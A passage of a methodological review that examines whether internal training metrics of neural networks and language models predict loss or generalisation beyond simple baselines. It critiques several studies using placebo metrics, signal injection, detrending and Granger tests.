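Hyperparameters also greatly improved Naik and colleagues' forecasts. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the four hyperparameters to the loss and accuracy curves reduced the average error from about 7.5 to 4.0 percentage points. This is a bigger improvement than the internal signals gave, and it needs no extra measurement, because the developer chose the hyperparameters. The important comparison is therefore between forecasts that use curves and hyperparameters and forecasts that also use internal signals, but neither the main results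 nor the appendices report it.

The paper's discussion claims that the internal signals still help once the model includes hyperparameters, but the gains it cites from the table above come from models without hyperparameters. The main forecast for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which had an average error of 3.23 points, doesn't settle the question either, because it also used extra summary statistics and the researchers measured its error on different runs. They could make the missing comparison without any new training, because they recorded all the necessary quantities.

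Naik and colleagues suggest that the signals help identify a run that fails even though its hyperparameters usually work. Testing this directly would require several seeds per configuration, but the collection contains only one run of each.

They also ran a harder test, forecasting for architectures or datasets that were absent from the fitting data. A forecasting model fitted to ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 ranked the multilayer perceptron's runs on the same images with a Spearman correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for one fitted to multilayer perceptrons. When the model fitted to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was applied to ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation was 0.52 and the average error was 31 points. Other transfers worked much better. All of these forecasts included the internal signals, so they don't show whether the signals helped or hurt transfer.

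### A gradient metric for language models

*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) includes hyperparameters in its baseline and holds out whole experimental conditions for testing. Its metrics describe what happens to gradients at the final layer of a language model, which turns an internal state with $D$ numbers into scores for $V$ possible words or word fragments. $V$ is usually much larger than $D$. The gradient with respect to the scores has $V$ dimensions, but at most $D$ of them can pass back into the rest of the network.

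In *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), Godey and Artzi argue that this compression harms training, and report that it removes 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's length. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the scores and $P$ keeps only the directions that can pass back, the share of its length that survives is

$$\frac{\lVert Pg\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

For example, if $g$ is (3, 4) and only the first direction can pass back, the share is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

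Murugan collected 894 checkpoints from 37 experimental conditions. The baseline model predicted learning from the current loss, training progress, learning rate, model width, dataset and experimental method. Murugan then added one gradient metric at a time and tested each model on a held-out condition. Adding the surviving share reduced the error in predicting final loss by 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 23.0 per cent better to 3.4 per cent worse. For the loss over the next stretch of training, the reduction was 3.1 per cent, with an interval from 11.7 per cent better to 5.0 per cent worse. The other metrics were similarly uncertain or unhelpful.

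These intervals don't rule out a useful contribution, since most of the first one lies on the side of improvement. They also show that 894 checkpoints can contain little information. There are about 24 checkpoints per condition, many from the same runs, and Murugan warns that they are not independent. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most about 2.3 million parameters.

Murugan tested the causal claim separately by restricting only the gradient passed back from the final layer, leaving the model's predictions and the final layer's updates unchanged. In the larger model, halving the number of directions available to that gradient raised the validation loss by 0.059, while replacing the final layer with one of half the rank raised it by 0.180. The directions that reach the rest of the network therefore matter, but these results don't show that the directions blocked by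 an ordinary final layer would help, or that the surviving share adds information to the baseline.

### Placebo metrics

A metric can improve predictions on unseen runs even if it is related to the target only through the baseline. In the earlier example of 16 runs, the metric and the test loss shared a bend that a straight line in training loss misses. With enough runs, adding the metric to a straight-line baseline would roughly halve the squared error on unseen runs, because the metric lets the model fit that bend.

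A placebo metric measures how large this effect is. The researcher splits the metric $M_i$ for each run into the part that the baseline quantities $B_i$ predict and a residual $e_i$, then swaps the residuals between runs:

$$M_i = f(B_i) + e_i \qquad\qquad \tilde M_i = f(B_i) + e_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $\pi(i)$ is the run whose residual goes to run $i$. The four runs from the section on partial correlations would give a placebo like this:

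| Run | Metric predicted from loss | Own residual | Real metric | Residual from | Placebo metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 | Run 4 (+1.5) | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.5 | 4.5 | Run 3 (−2.5) | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −2.5 | 3.5 | Run 2 (+0.5) | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | +1.5 | 9.5 | Run 1 (+0.5) | 8.5 |

The placebo has the same relationship to the loss as the real metric, but its residuals are unrelated to the runs they are now assigned to. The researcher repeats the whole comparison with many such placebos. If a large share of them improve predictions as much as the real metric does, the improvement is not evidence that the metric adds information.

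The function $f$ has to capture any bend in the relationship. In the example with 16 runs, a straight-line $f$ would leave the bend in the residuals, and swapping the residuals would remove it from the placebos. The real metric would then beat its placebos despite adding nothing. If $f$ used a separate average for each level of training loss, the placebos would keep the bend and do about as well as the real metric. Placebos also don't protect against noise in the baseline, because swapping residuals breaks the link between the metric and the underlying quality that the loss measures imperfectly.

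Swaps also have to stay within groups, such as families of models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.839 between a metric called ANC and transfer scores across 21 models. Shuffling the scores freely among the models gave a p-value of 0.0001. Shuffling them only within each family gave 0.405, so there is little evidence that ANC separates models of the same family. Another metric, ILO, passed both tests.

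Simpler placebo tests can be too easy to pass. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) shuffles the outcomes and reruns the comparison, after which the added predictors should give almost no improvement. This detects improvements that come only from adding columns. But shuffling also breaks the baseline's link with the outcome, so the test can't detect a metric that helps only by correcting the shape of the baseline's fit to the outcome.

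### A placebo test on modular addition

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used this kind of placebo on a one-layer Transformer that learns addition modulo 97. Each of the 15 seeds had one run at a weight decay of 0.5 and another at 1.0. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same batches, so Truong always kept them together when splitting the data.

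The target is not the final test loss but a checkpoint's response to a disturbance. Truong makes two copies of the checkpoint and trains both on identical batches. One copy trains with three times the usual weight decay for 200 steps, then returns to normal. The response is the difference in test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint, on a logarithmic scale:

$$D = \log_{10} L_{\text{pulse}} - \log_{10} L_{\text{no pulse}}$$

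If the pulse leaves the test loss at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the response is 0.30.

A metric can't predict a target that is mostly noise, so Truong repeated the experiment three times from each of 114 checkpoints, using ten new seeds. After allowing for differences between seeds and runs, 93 per cent of the variance in response was between checkpoints and 7 per cent was between repeats. By 2,000 steps, the share between checkpoints had fallen to 53 per cent, so the later analyses use 500 steps.

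The baseline consists of the weight norm and the logarithms of the current training loss and test loss. Truong included the current test loss because otherwise a metric that merely tracked it might seem to predict the response. The study tests 15 internal metrics: five based on the singular values of the weights, five on activations and outputs, and five on gradients and weight updates.

A quadratic regression on the three baseline quantities predicted most of these metrics well on unseen seeds. The median $R^2$ was 0.92 for the weight metrics, 0.89 for the activation and output metrics and 0.91 for the gradient metrics. So only about a tenth of a typical metric's variance could add information beyond the baselines. The cosine similarity between the gradient and the weights was an exception, with an $R^2$ of 0.52.

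Truong then tested whether the metrics' residuals help to predict the response. Truong first subtracted each seed's average from the residuals and from the response to remove stable differences between seeds. A linear model of the 15 residuals predicted the adjusted response on unseen seeds with an $R^2$ of 0.095 to 0.175, depending on how strongly the model shrank its coefficients. Permutation tests gave p-values of 0.0005 to 0.005.

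This is evidence that the metrics contain information beyond weight norm and loss, but a developer couldn't use it as a forecast, because nobody knows a new seed's average response in advance. Truong calls the result within-run, but both runs in a pair share one average, so differences between the two weight-decay settings may contribute to the $R^2$. The permutation test allows for this by shuffling values only within a setting.

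The result also needs replication. Truong designed the analysis using five of the 15 seeds, and the other ten were new only for the test of whether responses are repeatable. The study is a single-author preprint that covers one small task, one architecture and one kind of disturbance.

A harder test uses the metrics to match checkpoints from different runs. Each checkpoint is paired with the one that a model predicts will respond most similarly. The partner must come from a different seed and the other weight-decay setting, but have a similar weight norm and training loss. The baseline model compares checkpoints using the baseline quantities, and the larger model also uses the distances between their internal metrics. Adding those distances reduced the average difference in response between partners by 16.1 per cent.

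The gain of 16.1 per cent is not clearly larger than the gains from placebos. To make the placebos, Truong swapped the residuals of all 15 metrics between seeds as a single block, which preserves the relationships between the metrics, and repeated the matching 100 times. The median placebo gain was 12.9 per cent, and 30 per cent of the placebos matched or exceeded 16.1 per cent.

A further experiment shows that most of the placebo gain came from the metrics' dependence on the baseline. Truong built 15 artificial metrics that depended on the baseline in the same way as the real ones but had random residuals. Their placebos had a median gain of 11.4 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for the real metrics' placebos in the same experiment. When the artificial metrics were pure noise, unrelated to the baseline, the median was only 3.1 per cent. Using pure noise as the placebo would therefore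 have greatly underestimated the improvement to expect from a metric that adds no information.

The failure to match checkpoints is consistent with the earlier success in predicting responses. Suppose only one of five metrics is related to the response. Checkpoints X and Y have the same value of that metric but differ by 1 on each of the other four, so the distance between them is 2. X and Z differ by 1.5 on the useful metric and agree on the rest, so the distance between them is 1.5. Matching by distance would pair X with Z, but a regression could learn to ignore the other four metrics and predict that X and Y will respond alike. Truong leaves open whether a regression would predict responses across runs without the adjustment for each seed's average.

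### Injecting a known signal

The metric may also fail to beat its placebos because the test is too weak. One way to find out is to add an artificial signal of known strength to the metric and see when the test detects it. Truong took the part of the response that the baseline could not predict, standardised it to get a signal $s_i$, and added it to the residual of every metric:

$$e_i' = e_i + \alpha\,\sigma_e\,s_i$$

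Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of that metric's residuals and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. Truong then repeated the matching and the placebo comparison for each value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the gain was 17.6 per cent, and the placebos still matched or exceeded it about a fifth of the time. At $\alpha = 1$ the gain was 27.2 per cent, and the placebos matched or exceeded it less than 2 per cent of the time.

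A signal with $\alpha = 1$ is strong. If it is unrelated to the original residuals, it makes up half the variance of the new residuals and has a correlation of about 0.71 with them. It is also present in all 15 metrics. On Truong's scale for comparing injected and real signals, detection required a score of 0.710, while the real metrics scored 0.092.

Truong concludes that an insensitive test is unlikely to explain why the metrics failed to beat the placebos, but makes no claim about signals below the threshold. The calibration does make a strong linear signal unlikely. But the signal measured in the real metrics was nearly eight times weaker than the test needed to detect it, so the test could easily have missed a real contribution of that size.

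Injection would also help interpret Murugan's wide intervals. One could add signals of different strengths to the surviving gradient share, leaving out the same 37 conditions each time, to find how strong the metric's contribution must be for the comparison to detect it reliably.

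## Language models: shared trends in size, data and training time

Training a large language model is expensive, so researchers who test internal metrics on language models rarely have dozens of comparable runs. They usually compare many checkpoints of one model, or models that differ in size and amount of training text. Shared trends are a problem in both cases, because the loss and the metrics both change during training, and model size and training data affect both.

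### Two unrelated quantities that drift

In this example with eight checkpoints, a metric rises by an average of 2 per checkpoint and the test loss falls by an average of 0.2. The two are otherwise unrelated.

| Checkpoint | Metric | Change in metric | Metric minus its trend | Test loss | Change in loss | Loss minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | | +1 | 3.9 | | +0.1 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
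| 3 | 15 | +2 | −1 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 19 | +4 | +1 | 3.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 21 | +2 | +1 | 2.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 21 | 0 | −1 | 2.9 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 7 | 23 | +2 | −1 | 2.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 8 | 27 | +4 | +1 | 2.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The raw correlation is −0.95. It falls to zero after detrending, which subtracts the best-fitting line over time from each series. It is also zero after differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint.

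Detrending with a straight line leaves a shared bend if both curves flatten late in training, as loss curves usually do. It also doesn't fully correct for random drift. If two quantities each take independent random steps, neither has a fixed direction, but the correlation between their paths has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and saving more checkpoints doesn't reduce it. Differencing solves the problem of this drift because the steps themselves are independent.

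Differencing can hide a real relationship because it removes slow changes and keeps measurement noise. A metric that follows the loss over thousands of steps may show no correlation with it from one checkpoint to the next. A near-zero correlation after differencing is therefore weak evidence that a metric is useless.

Even without a trend, neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. If the correlation between one checkpoint and the next is $a$ for the metric and $b$ for the loss, and fades steadily with distance, then $n$ checkpoints are worth roughly

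$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent observations for testing a correlation. With 50 checkpoints and $a = b = 0.9$, that is about 5.

### Effective rank in 108 finished models

Kulkarni and colleagues avoided the checkpoint problem by comparing finished models. They trained 18 variants at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The variants also differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training.

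They tested three metrics of the final weight matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary: its effective rank, the average cosine similarity between its rows, and its isotropy. Isotropy measures how evenly the rows $w_i$ spread over the matrix's principal directions $c$:

$$I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)} \qquad\qquad Z(c) = \sum_i e^{\,c\cdot w_i}$$

A value of 1 means the rows are spread evenly in all directions. The other two metrics are the effective rank and average cosine similarity of the final layer's activations.

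The table shows how each metric relates to loss on text like the training data. The second column adjusts only the loss, using a linear regression on size and number of tokens, and the third does the same using a scaling law. The partial correlations control for all the hyperparameters. The last column is the gain in $R^2$ on held-out models from adding the metric to a baseline of size, tokens and compute.

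| Metric | Raw Spearman | Loss adjusted linearly | Loss adjusted by scaling law | Partial Spearman | Added $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, weights | −0.699 | −0.209 | −0.724 | −0.130 | −0.003 |
| Cosine similarity, weights | 0.601 | 0.233 | 0.635 | −0.170 | 0.001 |
| Isotropy, weights | −0.241 | −0.155 | −0.333 | −0.280 | 0.029 |
| Effective rank, activations | 0.773 | −0.008 | 0.729 | −0.122 | 0.009 |
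| Cosine similarity, activations | 0.388 | −0.174 | 0.337 | −0.033 | −0.001 |

The effective rank of the activations has the strongest raw correlation, but that correlation disappears after linear adjustment for size and tokens. The effective rank of the weight matrix has a partial correlation of only −0.130, and including it slightly worsens predictions for held-out models.

The scaling-law column seems to contradict this, because its correlations are almost as strong as the raw ones. A scaling law predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$:

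$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Kulkarni and colleagues take the remaining correlations as evidence that the metrics reflect something other than size and data. But a well-fitted scaling law should remove most of the differences that a linear regression removes. The activation rank's correlation falls from 0.773 to −0.008 with the linear adjustment but only to 0.729 with the scaling law, so the scaling law probably fitted badly and left much of the effect of size in the loss.

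The evidence for adding information is strongest for isotropy, which has a significant partial correlation and the largest gain in $R^2$. Weight decay may explain both results. It strongly affects isotropy, and the baseline for the $R^2$ comparison doesn't include it. The partial correlation does control for weight decay, but the smallest models did best with little weight decay and larger ones with more. A regression that gives size and weight decay separate effects can't capture that interaction, and isotropy may be a proxy for it.

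The appendix also contains a second set of partial correlations for the same comparison, with −0.261 for effective rank and −0.346 for isotropy. With 108 independent models and six controls, the confidence interval for effective rank would be −0.32 to 0.07 using the first value and −0.43 to −0.07 using the second. Whether effective rank retains a statistically detectable link to loss therefore depends on which table is correct. The 108 models may also cover only 84 distinct configurations, because the published list of settings includes the same reference configuration five times for each size.

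Analysing each size separately removes size as a confounder. The raw correlation between effective rank and loss was between −0.61 and −0.71 at every size, while the partial correlations ranged from 0.02 for the smallest models to −0.48 for the largest. Kulkarni and colleagues mark only the −0.48 as significant, but they seem to ignore the four or five controls, which use up much of the information in 18 models. If we allow for five controls, the confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.82 to 0.09.

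The hyperparameters explain much of the raw correlation. Larger batches raised the effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. A higher learning rate at the end of training raised both the effective rank and the loss. The models trained on more text were also trained with larger batches, so the extra text may not have caused their higher effective rank.

None of these baselines contains a loss. This matters more when the target is performance after further changes to the model than when it is the final loss, which anyone with the finished model can measure. For example, Kulkarni and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, which saves memory but can damage a model. Effective rank had a partial correlation of −0.210 with the resulting loss on familiar text. Some of the smallest models had a good loss and a very low effective rank beforehand, but became much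 worse afterwards. Effective rank might identify such models where the original loss can't, but testing this would require including the original loss in the baseline.

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) is another promising case, because the original loss didn't reliably predict the loss after fine-tuning. For models fine-tuned on Python code, adding the activations' effective rank raised $R^2$ by 0.071, the largest gain in the study. Kulkarni and colleagues say this doesn't carry over to mathematical text, but the gain there was still 0.030, with a partial correlation of −0.308. In both cases, higher rank went with lower loss once other settings were held constant. The raw correlations were about +0.91, which wrongly suggests that higher rank goes with higher loss.

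### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* offers a harder test of internal metrics, because the scores to be predicted don't follow a steady trend. The study tests language models on questions where a superficial pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one test, the worked examples are sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the final question breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion, while its training loss looked stable. A metric that predicted these jumps would provide information that the loss doesn't.

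The researchers computed seven metrics, two from activations and five from gradients, at every layer. For each of 14 datasets, they correlated each metric across checkpoints with the probability the model gave to correct answers. They then reported the layers with the strongest positive and strongest negative correlations. These correlations averaged 0.35 to 0.56 in absolute value, depending on the metric, compared with 0.4 for the random baseline.

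Picking the best layer, like picking the best epoch, can produce a correlation of this size by chance. The study doesn't describe how it constructed the random metric, and this affects how fair the comparison is. Real metrics change gradually between checkpoints, so a metric with a fresh random value at each checkpoint would usually produce smaller correlations than a useless metric that also changes gradually. One solution is to shift the real metric's values in time, moving those past the end back to the beginning. This preserves their gradual changes but breaks their alignment with accuracy.

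The correlations' inconsistent signs are a bigger problem than their averages. On one dataset, the effective rank of the activations had a correlation of +0.65 with the probability of correct answers at one layer and −0.67 at another. The average similarity between the gradients of different examples had the highest average correlation, but on one dataset its correlation ranged from +0.40 at one layer to −0.95 at another. Even at the same layer, some well-performing checkpoints had high activation rank and others had low rank. Someone using these metrics on a new model would have to know in advance which layer to measure and which sign to expect.

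Researchers could use some datasets to choose the layer and sign, then test that choice on the rest, or choose them using one model and test them on another. Testing on later checkpoints of the same model is less convincing, because the choice may depend on a slow drift that continues into those checkpoints.

Short tests of behaviour are also a strong baseline. The researchers used their question sets to pick one checkpoint that generalised well and one that generalised badly. After both received the same training in mathematics, the first scored 36.3 per cent on difficult science questions and the second 29.8 per cent. A comparison of two checkpoints is weak evidence, though the first also beat several other nearby checkpoints. An internal metric for choosing checkpoints should be compared with both the loss and short tests like these.

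### Expert routes and a handful of checkpoints

In their study of OLMoE, Li and colleagues report much stronger correlations for two metrics of how text moves through the model. For each text, they list the sub-networks, called experts, that receive most of the weight in each layer. The first metric is the distance between two texts, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. For example, one deletion turns 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5. The second metric, consistency, measures how smoothly a text's route changes between neighbouring layers.

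These are the metrics' Spearman correlations with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints, alongside those of the losses:

| Predictor | Maths | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route distance | −0.949 | −0.928 | −0.975 | −0.949 |
| Route consistency | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| Training loss | −0.211 | −0.205 | 0.410 | 0.949 |
| Validation loss | −0.105 | 0.872 | −0.462 | −0.316 |

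Li and colleagues sampled ten checkpoints but in each domain used only those after accuracy began its sustained rise. They don't state how many remained, but the correlations suggest four to six. When two quantities have the same order except for one tie in one of them, Spearman's coefficient is 0.949 with four observations, 0.975 with five and 0.986 with six. The row for route consistency has exactly these values. In the code column, the values for the losses fit five checkpoints and those for the route metrics fit six, so the two sets of correlations may come from different checkpoints.

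With four independent observations, two unrelated quantities would rank them in the same or exactly opposite order one time in twelve. Checkpoints are not independent, and choosing only those from the period when accuracy was rising makes the problem worse. If accuracy never fell in that period, the checkpoint number would also correlate with accuracy at 0.949, 0.975 or 0.986. The route metrics may therefore reflect only how long the model has trained.

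The comparison with the training loss also favours the metrics less than it seems to. For chemistry, the training loss has exactly as strong a rank correlation with accuracy as the route metrics, but with the wrong sign, so higher loss goes with higher accuracy. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary losses don't reflect the change from memorising to generalising. A simpler explanation is that the loss barely changed over these checkpoints, so a small upward drift or some noise determined the sign. The loss would also look flat if Li and colleagues calculated it only on memorised examples, which by their definition have a settled loss.

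The validation loss does not match the target very closely either. In chemistry, for instance, Li and colleagues calculated it on textbook material, while the target was accuracy on multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning. Validation questions in the same format would make a stronger baseline.

Routes became more similar among texts from the same domain, but the distance between mathematical texts and code rose and fell without a steady trend. This is evidence against a uniform drift in routing and supports Li and colleagues' idea that the model develops shared ways of processing related texts. It doesn't show that the route metrics predict accuracy better than training time does. A better test would use many more checkpoints and at least one other model, and check whether unusually large changes in routing come before unusually large gains in accuracy.

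### Granger tests and the spectral edge

A Granger test asks whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. For a metric $g$ and validation loss $L$ with $p$ past checkpoints, the larger forecasting model is

$$L_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i L_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} c_i\, g_{t-i} + e_t$$

The baseline leaves out the metric's terms. If the sum of squared errors over $n$ checkpoints is $S_0$ for the baseline and $S_1$ for the larger model, the test statistic is

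$$F = \frac{(S_0-S_1)/p}{S_1/(n-2p-1)}$$

A large $F$ means that the metric improves the forecast by more than extra coefficients alone usually would. People often say that the metric then "Granger-causes" the loss, but the test measures added predictive value, not causation. A third factor that affects the metric first and the loss later would produce the same result.

Xu (*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, 2026) applied the test to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, using a metric that describes the direction of training. Xu took the change in all the weights between neighbouring checkpoints, collected $W$ consecutive changes in a matrix, and calculated its singular values. If the weights move in three consistent directions plus noise, the third singular value, $\sigma_3$, should be well above the fourth, $\sigma_4$. The ratio $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ then marks what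 Xu calls the spectral edge.

With a window of ten changes, the validation loss accounted for 87.8 per cent of the variance in this ratio. Xu removed that part and found that the remainder still helped forecast the loss ($p = 0.018$), reducing the squared error by 11.8 per cent, or the typical error by about 6 per cent. With one past checkpoint and 48 observations, the formula gives $F = 6.0$, which matches the published p-value.

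Removing the loss from the ratio first makes the result sound stricter than it is, because the baseline forecast already contains the past loss. If the remainder is the ratio minus a multiple of the loss at the same checkpoint, adding it gives the same forecasts, and the same $F$, as adding the original ratio. If Xu used losses from several checkpoints to calculate the remainder, the remainder could bring in older losses that the baseline lacks, and some of the improvement would then come from the loss itself.

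The p-value also relies on assumptions that these data don't satisfy well. A standard Granger test assumes that both series fluctuate around stable levels and that the forecasting errors are independent. Xu's 60 checkpoints span a switch from one collection of web text to another, when the validation loss fell abruptly from 3.29 to 3.16. The loss later reached 3.10, then rose as the model overfitted. The switch would affect both the loss and the direction of the weight changes, so it may account for much of the apparent relationship between them. Xu removed a cubic trend before calculating correlations at different time lags, but doesn't mention doing so for the Granger tests.

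Overlapping windows make the metric change smoothly even if the underlying weight changes don't. With $W = 10$, neighbouring values share nine of their ten weight changes, and only five of the 50 windows can be completely separate. A smooth metric can improve the forecast by following a trend that the baseline's few past losses miss, even if it contains no information specific to the weights. Xu could test for this by applying the same windows to artificial weight changes that have no link to the loss, then repeating the Granger test many times.

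The direction of the result changes with the window length:

| Window length | Metric helps forecast loss | Loss helps forecast metric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $p = 0.046$ | $p = 1.7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 20 | $p = 0.002$ | $p = 0.093$ |
| 30 | $p = 0.032$ | $p = 0.003$ |

With a window length of 10, the loss forecasts the metric much better than the metric forecasts the loss. At 20, only the metric significantly helps forecast the other, and at 30 each significantly helps forecast the other. Xu attributes the metric's lead to longer windows including more of the training history. But including older history would normally make a metric respond later, so the lead needs another explanation.

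One possibility is that the Granger tests dated each window by its first weight change, as Xu's notation does. The metric would then include weight changes from after the loss it was forecasting. Other results suggest that the analysis used the last change instead, since the metric detected the new text 200 steps after the switch and not before it. Dating every window by its last checkpoint would avoid the ambiguity.

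Xu also chose the ratio after comparing all of them with the validation loss. The stated rule places the edge at the largest ratio, which in GPT-2 is the first or second, not the third. The second ratio marked the edge in a smaller model, but in GPT-2 it had the weakest correlation with the loss (0.21, compared with 0.87 for the third). A fair p-value would have to allow for the choice of ratio as well as the window length and number of past checkpoints.

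Combining five metrics reduced the squared forecasting error even more, by 94.6 per cent at a window length of 10, but this result is harder to interpret. The published statistics imply that the model estimated 19 coefficients, 15 of them for the metrics, from about 47 observations. Fifteen columns of random numbers in place of the metric terms would reduce the squared error by about 35 per cent on average. The rest of the reduction could reflect a real relationship or shared trends, and forecasts for a run not used to fit the model would help to distinguish these explanations.

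Xu trained the smaller model with four seeds. After detrending, the strongest correlations between the spectral edge and the validation loss, one per run, had absolute values of 0.74, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. In two of the runs, a simpler metric, the length of the average weight change, correlated more strongly than the edge did. Xu reports Granger results only for the single GPT-2 run, advises caution about the p-values, and accepts that the spectral edge has no practical advantage over measuring validation loss at this scale. Xu claims an advantage in grokking, but that comparison also needs to include validation loss.

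### Removing familiar performance from unfamiliar scores

The same kind of control works on a model's outputs. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* fine-tuned language models from two families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It measured accuracy at several checkpoints on the familiar dataset and on seven unfamiliar ones, then calculated partial correlations between the unfamiliar scores, controlling for familiar accuracy.

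The mixed signs of these partial correlations count against the idea that a general ability to handle unfamiliar data drove the scores, because such an ability should have made most of them positive. The correlations also didn't become consistently stronger in larger models. Performance could also differ greatly between datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on one of the familiar datasets, averaged 86.0 per cent on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7 per cent, about chance, on another.

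Regressing on familiar accuracy removes a shared trend only if familiar accuracy follows that trend. Suppose familiar accuracy peaks a third of the way through fine-tuning, while two unfamiliar scores keep rising. The residuals of both scores will then rise after the peak and correlate strongly, even if nothing but training time links them. Adding the training step to the regression would help, as would checking whether the correlation remains after differencing the scores.

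The mixed signs also make it harder to validate an internal metric on a single unfamiliar dataset. If one test score does little to predict another once performance on familiar data is known, a metric that improves predictions of the first score may not improve predictions of the second. Researchers who claim that a metric predicts generalisation broadly therefore need to test it on several unfamiliar datasets, including performance on familiar data in the baseline each time.
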